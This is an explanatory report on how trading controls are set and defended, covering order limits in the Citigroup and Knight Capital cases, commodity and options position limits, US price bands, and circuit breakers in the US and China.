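The two British regulators' notices emphasize different amounts because the regulators measured the basket at different points. The PRA's $196 billion is the amount sent to the electronic trading system. The FCA's $189 billion is the amount that reached the algorithm after the system refused seven orders because of missing data and closed markets. The FCA's press release counts those seven orders as blocked, so it gives the blocked amount as $255 billion rather than $248 billion.

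The algorithm was meant to spread the sales over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders, about 14 minutes after placing them. Citigroup lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares fell just over 4% in the first five minutes.

The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, with a threshold of $4 billion by 2022. London had a soft block at $100 million, but the software couldn't calculate the basket's value without market data, so the warning didn't include that value. A guardrail that can't calculate the quantity it limits should refuse the order, for the same reason that a wrapper should refuse to trade on an old reference price.

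The hard block on each stock was $2 billion, or 34 times the value of the entire basket the trader had intended to sell. Another hard block, at 95% of average daily volume, covered only orders sent directly to the market, not those sent through an algorithm. The FCA concludes that this block would have stopped the whole basket if it had applied. Within 11 days of the accident, Citigroup had extended it to the algorithm's orders, adopted the $4 billion basket limit used in New York and cut the limit per stock to $250 million.

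The PRA also examined how the firm maintained its thresholds. Every year the owner of each threshold in the electronic trading systems had to justify it or propose a new one, and a separate risk team was supposed to challenge the answer. An outside review found that the firm couldn't always show that the team had done so. It also found one threshold recorded incorrectly and no record of the volume and price controls in the order-entry system. In a system that quotes prices to clients, traders changed the maximum value about 985 times in 14 months without approval, which they didn't know they needed. Of these changes, 31 were increases.

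A correct limit has no effect if the control that enforces it is off. In 2021 Citigroup's technology staff disabled some redundant checks, and a software bug also switched off the control on repeated orders. The system then generated more than a million orders in one stock, at about 600 a second.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

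### Knight Capital's unconnected position limit

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had a position limit on the account where its losses built up, but exceeding the limit didn't stop the orders. CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that on 1 August 2012 a coding defect left the firm's router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, unable to recognize when orders had filled, so it kept sending more. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that the router sent four million unintended orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm traded more than 397 million shares, roughly 100 for each unintended order, so no sensible limit on order size would have caught the problem.

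*Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how trades took a Knight account past its position limit. Knight hadn't linked the account to an automated control that would refuse orders once the whole firm exceeded its capital threshold, and instead relied on people to watch its exposure. The router kept sending orders while staff looked for the fault. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Quimbee's study guide to the case, puts the loss at $460 million.

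A lower position limit would have made no difference. Knight also had no control, at the last point before orders reached the market, that compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. The SEC listed this failure among its charges. Such a check would have found far more orders leaving than entering. Nobody acted on internal emails that had identified an error before the market opened. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

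### How much do the cases settle?

The cases show that some limits are indefensible, but they are little help to a firm choosing between 20,000 and 25,000 shares. In the Citigroup case, a hard block on basket size set anywhere between $58 million and $444 billion would have allowed the intended trade and stopped the mistaken one. New York's $4 billion limit falls in that range, but so do $400 million and $40 billion.

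The FCA accepts that Citigroup's changes were enough to prevent a similar incident, but they would be less useful against a smaller error. If the trader had correctly chosen the dollar field but typed an extra zero, the basket would have been worth $580 million, far below the new limit. Its average order would have been about $1.7 million, so the limit per stock would probably not have helped either.

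The same number can appear as a fault in one case and a remedy in another. SEC Actions lists a hard block of $250 million per order among Merrill Lynch's ineffective thresholds, while Citigroup chose $250 million when it tightened its limit per stock. (The summary calls Merrill Lynch's figure a quantity limit, but it is in dollars, so it was presumably a limit on value.) These cases don't necessarily contradict each other, because the firms traded in different markets and had different controls around the limit, but a firm can't defend a $250 million limit by pointing to Citigroup.

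The closest thing to a comparison of two moderate values concerns another Citigroup control, which suspended an order if the share price moved too far after the order arrived. The firm raised this threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and didn't review it until after the accident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA finds that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales, but it doesn't estimate by how much, or how many sound orders that threshold would have interrupted in the two years before the accident. Its comparison therefore can't show that 5% was the better choice overall. The FCA has a much stronger case against the firm for not reviewing the increase sooner.

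All three firms had warnings before their accidents. Merrill Lynch had asked for help with erroneous trades more than 200 times, and Knight had its emails. Citigroup had a working example in New York, and the PRA had been criticizing its controls since 2018. Regulators may still have judged the limits partly in hindsight. After an accident, investigators already know which order got through, so any threshold that would have stopped it looks obvious. Firms with the same limits and better luck are less likely to be investigated. A firm with a moderate limit and no earlier warnings therefore can't learn much from these cases about how a regulator would treat it.

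All three firms also settled, so no court in these cases had to decide what "reasonably designed" or "appropriate" requires, or to hear a firm argue that a lower limit would have cost its customers more than it saved.

None of the penalties was for a limit that was too tight. A firm bears the cost of its false blocks itself, while a missed error can bring a fine on top of the loss, so the firm has a reason to set lower limits. Citigroup's fines came to about $78 million at the exchange rate of the time, which made the loss and fines together about 2.6 times the loss alone. In the invented example of the $50 stock, the cheapest of the four limits drops from 25,000 shares to 10,000 once losses are more than 2.1 times the estimates. Fines as large relative to the loss as Citigroup's would therefore make 10,000 shares the cheapest limit if every missed error brought one, though most errors surely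 bring no fine. Some pressure toward lower limits is probably justified, because a firm's own loss leaves out the harm to investors who traded at the distorted prices.

### What examiners look for now

Routine examinations offer better guidance than the penalties because they take place whether or not there has been an accident. *Market Access Rule* sets out the 2026 findings of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. FINRA criticizes firms for setting thresholds that are unreasonable for their business model, and for failing to keep documents that show why their thresholds are reasonable. It expects firms to carry out a review at least once a year and to record the controls and thresholds they examined.

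FINRA also wants firms to use data on liquidity (the amount that others are ready to trade), including how quickly it recovers after an order uses it up. Average daily volume doesn't show how quickly that happens.

Several findings concern controls that fail in combination even though each works alone. Some firms check a customer's messages on each connection to the market without totaling them across connections. Others exempt certain types of orders from their price controls or let an exchange set their financial thresholds. When a firm sends a large order in pieces, FINRA suggests measuring the price against a benchmark from the time of the first piece. Unlike a collar around the last trade, this benchmark doesn't rise with the agent's own purchases.

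FINRA also recommends a process for substituting one source of reference data for another when data are missing, for example by using the last sale or the previous close when there is no current quote. Citigroup's software instead substituted −1 for the missing index price.

FINRA recommends that staff who release an order stopped by a soft block write down why, and that a supervisor separately review their reasons. A firm that lets a learned agent release its own orders would need a person to do at least the review.

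The FCA's 2025 review found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. It mostly criticised how firms managed them. Some firms hadn't clearly defined or documented who owned each control, and some compliance staff understood poorly how the controls worked. The better firms kept an inventory of their algorithms that named each one's owner, and some also listed each algorithm's risk limits. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator used attestations, which are formal statements by a firm about its compliance, with two of the ten. The review doesn't publish any thresholds or identify which values were adequate.

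Examiners can check records and ownership more easily than they can check whether a limit is right, and a firm can keep excellent records of a bad limit, as Merrill Lynch's reviews showed. FINRA recommends that firms also test whether their thresholds would stop an erroneous order in specific situations, such as a large order in a thinly traded stock. That test would have shown that Merrill Lynch's limit of 5 million shares was too high.

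The invented firm with the 20,000-share limit could answer the SEC staff's questions like this:

| Question | What the firm could record |
|---|---|
| Why this threshold? | Estimated costs are close to their lowest between 15,000 and 25,000 shares, and 20,000 is an easily remembered number in that range |
| How does it limit exposure? | One order is worth at most $1 million, or 2% of average daily volume; ten mistaken orders would lose about $1 million of the firm's $2 million capital |
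| How does the firm check it? | It counts false blocks and missed errors every month, and recalculates the range when the model is retrained or trading volume changes substantially |

The record's estimate of a $1 million loss assumes that someone stops the agent after ten orders, but Knight's router sent orders for 45 minutes. The firm also needs a threshold on total exposure that automatically blocks new orders. If that threshold is $10 million, counting both positions and open orders, a 10% loss comes to at most $1 million, whether the fault produces ten large orders or thousands of small ones.

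The staff's phrase "reasonable business judgment" seems to allow a firm to pick 20,000 partly because it is easy to remember, although none of the three cases tested this. Inventing a more precise reason would be riskier, because the exchanges found, among other things, that some of Merrill Lynch's written descriptions of its controls were incomplete or inaccurate.

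## How have legal position limits been justified?

A trading firm rarely has to defend its own position limits in public. But when a regulator or an exchange limits positions in commodity futures, or in options on stocks and funds, it has to publish the limit and give reasons for it, which opponents can challenge in written comments or in court.

### What the limits are meant to prevent

A futures contract is an agreement to deliver and pay for a set quantity of something, such as 5,000 bushels of corn, at a later date. Suppose the approved warehouses hold enough corn to settle 4,800 contracts, and one trader has bought 6,000 and refuses to sell any. The sellers can deliver on only 4,800, so they have to buy back the other 1,200 from that trader at almost any price the trader names. This is called a squeeze, or a corner if the trader has also bought up the corn in the warehouses. If a position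 limit held the trader to 1,200 contracts, the warehouses would have four times the corn needed to settle them.

Since 1936, US law has let regulators limit speculative positions to prevent sudden or unreasonable price changes. Such changes would also harm people who never trade futures, because farmers and grain buyers use the futures price in their own contracts. The current limits come from *Position Limits for Derivatives* (2021), a final rule by the CFTC, the US futures regulator.

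The limits don't apply to genuine hedges. In one of the CFTC's examples, an oil producer expects to pump 100,000 barrels and has agreed to sell 80,000 of them at a price that depends on future market prices. It may hedge all 100,000, because it doesn't yet know what any of them will sell for.

A firm must add together all the positions whose trading it controls, so two learned agents at the same firm share one legal limit. A wrapper that checks each agent separately could let the firm exceed that limit.

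### The US formula

The CFTC sets limits for 25 commodities. In the spot month, the period just before delivery, the rule is

$$\text{limit} \le 25\% \times \text{estimated deliverable supply}$$

Deliverable supply is the amount of the commodity that sellers could realistically deliver under the contract. The exchange that lists the contract provides the data and the CFTC verifies it, according to the law firm Katten's *CFTC Adopts New Rules on Position Limits for Derivatives*. The check matters because exchanges earn fees from trading, so they have a reason to prefer high limits. If an estimate is 30% too high, a limit set at 25% of the estimate is 32.5% of the actual supply.

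The spot-month limit for corn is 1,200 contracts (6 million bushels), up from 600. Under the formula, a limit that high requires an estimated supply of at least 24 million bushels.

Nine agricultural commodities also have federal limits outside the spot month. Most of these limits depend on open interest, the number of contracts that traders currently hold. The limit is 10% of the first 50,000 contracts and 2.5% of the rest. The corn limit of 57,800 contracts corresponds to an open interest of about 2,162,000:

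$$10\% \times 50{,}000 + 2.5\% \times 2{,}112{,}000 = 57{,}800$$

This limit is only 2.7% of the market, whereas a trader in a market of 50,000 contracts may hold 10%. Because the percentage falls as the market grows, the largest allowed positions grow more slowly than the market.

An earlier version of the formula, which the CFTC adopted in 2011 for commodities that previously had no federal limits, applied the 10% rate to only the first 25,000 contracts. Doubling that band to 50,000 contracts adds 1,875 contracts to the limit in any larger market. The change matters mostly in small markets. It raises the limit by 60%, from 3,125 to 5,000, in a market of exactly 50,000 contracts, but by only about 3% in a market the size of corn's.

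### Where the 25% came from

The 25% figure predates the current rule. In 1999 guidance, the CFTC told exchanges to keep spot-month limits at or below 25% of deliverable supply, and it used the same fraction in 2011 and 2021. Exchanges generally have to follow this ceiling for physical commodities without federal limits too, although Sullivan & Cromwell's *CFTC Adopts Final Rule for Position Limits* (2020) notes that they may submit other approaches for review.

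The CFTC's main argument is that a trader holding no more than a quarter of the supply would find it hard to corner or squeeze the market, and would probably spend more on the attempt than they earned. This is a good argument against a limit of 80%, but a much weaker one for choosing 25% over 20% or 30%, and it rests on the regulator's experience more than on any calculation. Even with a 25% limit, four traders acting together could hold contracts for the entire supply.

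One trader's total position can also exceed the 25%. *CFTC Position Limits Changes Part 2*, from the software company FundApps, explains that traders count contracts settled by delivery separately from those settled in cash. A trader can therefore hold the maximum in both, and a higher delivery price would make the cash-settled contracts more valuable.

The formula mostly loosened the limits. FundApps found that the new spot-month limits matched or exceeded the existing ones for all 25 commodities. Mondaq (2020) attributes the increases in the older agricultural limits to growth in deliverable supply. In *CFTC Finalizes New Limits* (Neeley, 2020), analyst Todd Hultman objected to higher limits for speculators, who in his view tend to push grain prices down further when there is a surplus. He welcomed the exemptions for hedgers and the exchange's power to set lower limits.

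The CFTC also had to defend dropping its Five-Day Rule, which barred several kinds of hedger from holding positions above the limit in the last five days of trading. The rule covered only the end of the spot period for agricultural contracts, which typically lasts two weeks, but would have covered the entire period for energy contracts, which typically lasts three days. The CFTC left the choice to the exchanges, some of which lower their limits in steps as delivery approaches. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy objected that the regulator would only monitor the exchanges' decisions after the fact. The CFTC replied that exchanges must submit their rules to it in advance.

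CME Group, which runs several futures exchanges, asked the CFTC to exclude from its position limits contracts that settle at a monthly average price, and the CFTC agreed. In a month with 22 trading days, pushing one day's price up by 10% moves the average by less than 0.5%, so manipulation would earn little.

### ISDA v. CFTC

In 2011 the CFTC adopted position limits for 28 commodities by three votes to two, but the rule never took full effect. The CFTC believed that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required it to impose limits whether or not they were necessary.

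Michael Dunn cast the deciding vote for the position limits rule, although he didn't believe in the limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012), he had earlier feared that they were "a cure for a disease that does not exist". He said that nobody had given the agency reliable economic analysis showing that speculation was harming the market or that limits would help, but he voted for the rule because he thought the law left him no choice.

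Two trade associations, ISDA and SIFMA, sued the CFTC. Under the act, the CFTC was to set limits "as appropriate" and in accordance with an older provision, which allowed the limits that the CFTC "finds are necessary". The CFTC argued that Congress had removed its discretion not to act. The associations argued that the older provision still required the agency to find limits necessary first. They added that the agency had covered only some commodities, which was hard to explain if it had no discretion.

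On 28 September 2012, the court struck down the rule and sent it back to the CFTC, finding that the statute did not plainly require the agency's reading. The first limits were due to start two weeks later (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Vacates Position Limit Rules*, 2012). Higher limits for the nine agricultural contracts survived because nobody had challenged them (Skadden, *Court Vacates CFTC Position Limit Rules*, 2012).

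The case concerned whether the CFTC had to show that limits were needed. The associations had also attacked the specific limits as arbitrary, but the court didn't decide that claim, so the case is no authority on whether 25% is a good limit.

The CFTC published further proposals in 2013 and twice in 2016, then withdrew them. *Derivatives Position Limits* (Futures and Derivatives Law Report, 2021) counts the rule it finally adopted as its fifth attempt. This time the CFTC accepted that it had to find limits necessary before setting them, and it made that finding for each of the 25 commodities. It chose contracts important for setting prices and for distributing the physical goods.

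### How US courts review a number

Courts rarely ask whether an agency chose the best number. In a 1928 Supreme Court dissent, Justice Holmes wrote that when a line must be drawn and logic can't fix it exactly, judges should accept it unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Modern courts apply a similar test to agencies. In *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the percentages at which the telecommunications regulator relaxed price controls on telephone companies. The court required only that the numbers be within a zone of reasonableness.

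An agency still has to explain how it chose its limit. In *Time Warner v. FCC* (2001), the same court reviewed a rule that no cable company could serve more than 30% of subscribers. The FCC had reasoned that a new channel needed access to 40% of the market. For that much to remain if the two largest companies both refused to carry the channel, each could have at most 30%. The court found no adequate evidence that the two would act together, and without that assumption the same arithmetic supported a limit of 60%. The FCC later adopted 30% again, and in *Comcast v. FCC* (2009) the court struck it down again because the FCC had not properly considered competition from satellite television.

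The cable limit failed because one of its assumptions changed the result by a factor of two. A court would be much less likely to overturn a 25% limit merely because someone preferred 24%. In the terms used earlier for a firm's order limit, judges examine the range closely but let the agency choose the point within it.

The main recent change came in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The court in the ISDA case had sent the unclear provision back for the CFTC to interpret, whereas a court today would have to interpret it itself. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency discretion through words such as "appropriate", so the decision probably changes little about how courts review the size of a limit once the agency's authority is clear.

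### The EU and Britain

The EU introduced commodity position limits in 2018. Its baseline is also 25% of deliverable supply in the spot month, but national regulators may adjust this to anywhere from 5% to 35%, or down to 2.5% for some foods, based on factors such as volatility and the number of traders. This lets regulators use local knowledge, but the 5% to 35% range is so wide that the limit depends mostly on their judgment.

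The larger difference from the US is in the other months, where the EU baseline is 25% of open interest, however large the market. In a market the size of US corn, that would allow about 540,000 contracts, more than nine times the US limit. Even the 5% minimum would allow 108,000. EU and US regulators use the same figure for the delivery month but differ widely on how much speculation is safe before it.

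In 2021 the EU narrowed its position limits to agricultural contracts and others it considers critical or significant, meaning those with an average open interest of at least 300,000 contracts over a year. The EU's markets authority had found that the original limits were holding back new and thinly traded contracts. Because a new contract needs a few large traders to get started, the limits were falsely blocking a whole market.

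Britain kept the EU system after Brexit, but a 2023 law moved the job of setting limits from the FCA to the trading venues. Under rules in force since July 2026, the FCA decides which contracts are critical and the venues set the limits for them within its framework, though the FCA can still step in. A venue sees trading daily and can react sooner than a regulator, but it also earns more when people trade more.

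Exchanges also use accountability levels, which resemble soft blocks. A trader who exceeds one may have to explain the position, and the exchange can order the trader to stop adding to it or to reduce it.

### Options on a bitcoin fund

The iShares Bitcoin Trust (IBIT) is a fund that holds bitcoin, and its shares trade on Nasdaq. An option on it gives the right to buy or sell 100 shares at a set price. The options exchange Nasdaq ISE has raised its position limit for these options fortyfold since the SEC first approved them.

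| SEC approval | Limit (contracts) | Share of the fund at the time | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 25,000 | about 0.4% | The lowest limit available for any option |
| July 2025 | 250,000 | 2.89%, when first proposed | The fund's size and trading volume qualify it under the exchange's general rule |
| April 2026 | 1,000,000 | 7.47% | The old limit impedes hedging, and three other funds have the same limit |

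The first limit on IBIT options, 25,000 contracts, seems to have been a precaution for a new kind of product, much like a firm's decision to start a new agent with a low threshold. It was not based on how much IBIT traded. *Nasdaq ISE Seeks SEC Approval to Raise Options Limits for IBIT*, reposted by the Union of Arab Banks, gives an average daily volume of 39.4 million shares around the start of 2025. At that rate, IBIT traded 100 million shares in three days, and the exchange's general rule allows 250,000 contracts for anything that trades that many in six months. One of the exchange's SEC filings from January 2026 shows that it also got permission to list options on several ether funds under the same 25,000-contract limit.

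The exchange's first request for an increase, published by the SEC (2025), replaced the limit of 25,000 with 250,000. The exchange then amended the request to put IBIT under the general rule, which gave the same number. PolicyRisk's *SEC Greenlights Bigger Bets on Bitcoin ETF Options* reports that the limit would be reviewed every six months. The general rule was a better justification than a number chosen for one fund, but it goes no higher than 250,000, so the exchange needed an exception for the next increase.

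Growth in trading volume explains only part of that increase. Average volume rose by 57% between the two requests, to 61.8 million shares a day, and a limit raised in proportion would have gone from 250,000 to about 392,000.

The reasons for 1,000,000 appear in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Nasdaq ISE, LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2026). The exchange compared IBIT with two groups of funds. Gold, silver and bitcoin-futures funds have limits of 250,000 contracts, which are worth 6.63%, 4.53% and 12.44% of their shares. Three funds that hold foreign stocks, known as EEM, FXI and EFA, have limits of 1,000,000. Applying each fund's ratio to IBIT gives these results:

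| If IBIT had the same ratio as | Ratio | Limit for IBIT (contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| The silver fund | Limit to shares in the fund | 606,000 |
| The gold fund | Limit to shares in the fund | 887,000 |
| The bitcoin-futures fund | Limit to shares in the fund | 1,664,000 |
| FXI | Limit to daily volume | 1,952,000 |
| EEM | Limit to daily volume | 2,098,000 |
| EFA | Limit to daily volume | 3,590,000 |

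The comparisons make a limit of 1,000,000 look moderate, but they would also support 700,000 or 3,000,000. They are also valid only if the other limits are right. FXI has the same limit as IBIT but one eighth of the assets, which could mean IBIT's limit is strict or FXI's is loose.

The exchange also calculated that the million contracts cover only 0.278% of all bitcoin. PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Pushes for Million-Contract Cap on Bitcoin Options Trading* (2026) reports that the calculation compares 100 million shares at $38.29 each, worth $3.8 billion, with about 20.5 million bitcoins at $66,938 each. The position is 7.47% of the fund, so comparing it with all bitcoin makes it look 27 times smaller. The comparison is relevant because the issuer can create new IBIT shares, which makes them harder to corner than a fixed supply would be. It is less useful for judging the risk of a brief disruption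 in the shares themselves. The SEC describes the comparison but bases its conclusion on the fund's shares, value and trading volume.

The SEC requires position limits on options to be low enough that nobody can disrupt the market by exercising options out of proportion to the supply and normal trading of the shares. It also says the limits must not be so low that they discourage investors who need to hedge. A firm setting its own limit faces similar risks, since a limit that is too high misses errors and one that is too low blocks legitimate trades. The SEC's order doesn't estimate the harm from either.

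The SEC cannot approve an exchange's proposal by simply accepting the exchange's claims. In *Susquehanna v. SEC* (2017), the appeals court in Washington sent back an approval because the SEC had relied on a clearing house's analysis without examining it properly. In the IBIT order, the SEC says several times that it reviewed the exchange's data, although most of the order's figures are the exchange's own. Nobody commented on the proposal, so the SEC never had to explain why a limit of 1,000,000 was better than 500,000.

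Other exchanges soon copied the number. MIAX described its SEC filing as competitive and cited the approval. Bitcoin News reports that NYSE Arca's identical limit took effect immediately.

### Do position limits work?

The evidence for position limits is thin. When the CFTC reviewed more than 100 studies for its 2013 proposal, it found no consensus on whether speculation distorts commodity prices or whether limits would help. Critics have argued that limits do harm. Jill Sommers, one of the commissioners who voted against the 2011 rule, expected it to hurt hedgers most and perhaps to raise food and energy prices. Hedgers are exempt from the limits, but they often need speculators to take the other side of their trades.

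Both views are difficult to test because squeezes are rare and the older agricultural limits have been in place for decades, so there are few similar markets without limits for comparison. The CFTC responded in 2011 that it could impose limits as a precaution, without waiting for proof of harm. That is a reasonable way to treat a rare and serious danger, but the same reasoning would justify a limit of almost any size.

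Two well-known failures had more to do with which positions the limits covered than with how high the limits were set. In 2006 the hedge fund Amaranth built very large positions in natural gas. When its exchange told it to reduce them, it moved much of its trading to a rival market without such controls. It collapsed a few weeks later. In March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled in a day as holders of short positions rushed to buy. The largest holder, a Chinese producer, had most of its position in private contracts with banks, which the exchange couldn't see. The US rule now counts many private contracts that are equivalent to futures.

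The case for limits is strongest in the delivery (or spot) month, because a squeeze depends simply on who holds the contracts and how much corn is in the warehouses. In other months, the case rests on the disputed claim that large speculative positions distort prices. The CFTC set limits only for the spot month on the 16 commodities it first brought under federal limits in 2021, which fits this difference.

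## How were price bands and market-wide halts set, and do they work?

Price bands and trading halts affect everyone in a market, including traders whose orders are sound, whereas a position limit stops only the trader who reaches it. US stock exchanges use two such market-wide guardrails. Limit Up-Limit Down prevents trades in a stock at prices too far from its recent average. Market-wide circuit breakers halt trading in all stocks when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day.

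### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Most stocks fell by less than 10% in the plunge, but some briefly traded at one cent. A halt based on an index can't catch a collapse in a single stock, so in 2013 the exchanges began to give each stock its own price band:

$$\text{band} = \text{reference price} \times (1 \pm p)$$

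A notice in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, defines the reference price as the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. The percentage *p* depends on the stock's tier and its previous closing price. Tier 1, according to Cboe's *Limit Up Limit Down FAQs*, contains the S&P 500, the Russell 1000 (an index of about 1,000 large companies) and selected exchange-traded funds. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* gives these percentages:

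| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

Suppose the $50 stock from the earlier examples is in Tier 1 and has averaged $50 over the past five minutes. Its band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. A faulty agent then sends a market order to sell 200,000 shares. The exchange fills the order from the bids at $49.90, $49.50 and so on down to $47.50, then stops. If the unsold shares are still on offer at $47.50 after 15 seconds, the exchange pauses the stock for five minutes and reopens it with an auction. Otherwise, trading continues. In Tier 2, the same order could push the price down to $45.

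The 15 seconds help to distinguish a temporary shortage of buyers from a real change in the stock's value. In a temporary shortage, new buyers usually arrive within seconds. If the company has just announced bad news, nobody wants the shares at $47.50, and the pause lets the price settle lower.

Because the reference price moves, the band limits how fast a stock can fall but not how far. If a stock drops steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the stock never reaches the 5% band even though it loses 45% in an hour. It would have to fall by about 2% a minute to reach the band.

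The table also has an abrupt step at $3. A Tier 1 stock that closed at $3.01 has a 5% band, from about $2.86 to $3.16, while one that closed at $3.00 has a 20% band, from $2.40 to $3.60. A one-cent difference in price doesn't change the risk of an error that much. The change at 75 cents causes no such jump, because 20% of 75 cents is exactly 15 cents.

The evidence on the bands is mixed. A paper by SEC staff found many pauses in Tier 2 stocks and no sign that clearly erroneous trades had become rarer. The bands may still have helped, since they limit how bad an erroneous price can be. In the Anadarko accident at Merrill Lynch in May 2013, the selling reached one cent in the last minute of the trading day, which the new bands didn't yet cover. Today's rule, which doubles the Tier 1 band near the close, would have stopped the selling at about $81.

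Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, a sharp fall at the opening triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders struggled to price funds when some of the stocks they held had stopped trading.

### From 250 points to 7%

Market-wide breakers are triggered by falls in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, the three thresholds for the next day are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The first two each halt trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day and only before 3:25 p.m. Reaching the third at any time ends trading for the day. The exchanges reached these values after several revisions.

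| Adopted | Thresholds | Fall they represented | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow | 12% and 19% | The crash of October 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points on the Dow | 5.4% and 8.5% | Nine years of rising share prices |
| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% on the Dow | The same | The halts of October 1997 |
| 2012 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | The same | The Flash Crash |

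On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 23%. The next day, heavy selling forced exchanges to stop trading in many stocks, options and futures at different times, amid rumors that major firms had failed. A presidential task force concluded that a planned halt would be better than a chaotic one. This reasoning implies that the threshold for a halt should be near the point where markets would otherwise break down, but it doesn't determine whether that point is a fall of 10%, 12% or 15%.

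The officials who proposed thresholds of 250 and 400 points expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12% and 20%. But the exchanges left the point values unchanged for more than eight years while share prices rose. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) notes that by July 1996 the thresholds amounted to only 4.5% and 7%. That month regulators approved halving the length of the halts, and early in 1997 they approved raising the thresholds to 350 and 550 points.

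Prices kept rising, and on 27 October 1997 the Dow fell far enough to reach both thresholds. The first halt came at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow was down only 4.54%, a fall it had equaled on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later the Dow reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. At the original 12%, the first halt would have required a fall of about 926 points.

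The SEC staff interviewed the busiest trading firms, and all of them said the first threshold was too low. Most had simply waited during the halt. The day after the halt, after an early drop, the Dow rose 4.7%.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. The SEC's stated reason was that breakers should act only in "a severe one-day decline of historic proportions," according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. Percentage thresholds also keep pace with the market as it rises, while thresholds set in index points shrink relative to it. The 10% and 20% thresholds roughly restored the 1988 levels. The 30% threshold was larger than any one-day decline on record, including the 1987 crash, which was less than 23%.

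The Flash Crash then exposed the opposite problem, a steep fall that didn't trigger a market-wide halt. The Dow had fallen 9.16% by 2:47 p.m., according to the SEC chairman's Senate testimony (Schapiro, 2010), which wasn't enough to trigger the 10% breaker. Even a 10% fall at that time wouldn't have stopped trading, because the first breaker didn't apply after 2:30 p.m.

The exchanges responded by lowering all three thresholds, moving the cutoff to 3:25 p.m. and cutting the halts to 15 minutes. The SEC's order approving the changes, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; BATS Y-Exchange, Inc* (2012), records their main argument that "somewhat lower" thresholds would be more meaningful because the breakers had not been triggered on an extraordinary day. This supports a threshold below 10% but not 7% in particular, since an 8% threshold would also have been reached in the Flash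 Crash. The SEC also counted 13 days since 1962 on which the market would have reached 7%, or about one every four years, and considered that rare enough.

The exchanges acknowledged in a later review that 7% was in effect a compromise. The halt at 4.5% in 1997 had seemed too early and the 10% threshold in 2010 too late, and 7% is about halfway between them. The exchanges had one observation on each side of their choice, which is more than most firms have when they set an order limit, though such a compromise is still easy to criticize.

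The justification for a threshold also depends on the length of the halt. In 1997, traders thought a 7% fall was much too small to close the market for the day. Today the same fall pauses trading for 15 minutes. A false alarm does less harm when the halt is shorter, so the best threshold is lower.

### China's two thresholds

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016, after sharp sell-offs the previous year. A 5% move in either direction in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day.

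The market hit both thresholds on 4 January. After trading resumed from the first halt, it took about six minutes for the index's loss to grow from 5% to 7%. On 7 January the same drop took about two minutes, and the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the breaker from the next day. MIT Sloan notes that it had closed the market on two of its first four days.

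The gap between the two thresholds was small. An index that reopens 5% down has to fall only another 2.1% from its new level to be 7% down. In the US, going from 7% to 13% takes a further fall of 6.5%. For a price that wanders randomly with no trend, the chance of falling by at least *d* at some point during a period is approximately

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where *s* is the volatility over the period and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If volatility over the rest of the day is 2%, the chance of reaching the second threshold is about 29% with the Chinese gap and about one in 800 with the American one. The small gap would therefore have made early closures common even if no trader had reacted to the breaker.

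But traders did have a reason to react, because after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that the market might close within minutes. The Dow's second threshold in October 1997 was also close to the first, only 2.7% below it, and also ended the session.

It is hard to say how much of the selling the breaker caused. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and China's currency was weakening. Prices in Shanghai fell by about 5% again on 11 January, after the breaker was gone. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied both days in the two main classes of Chinese shares and judged the breakers a failure. Two days in the same week are a small sample, but the design was poor whatever caused the selling, because a pause that was supposed to give traders time to think gave them a deadline instead.

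### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% breaker had its first real use at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when it halted the US market four times in ten days. The exchanges' review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), gives the time of each halt and the market's fall from the previous close.

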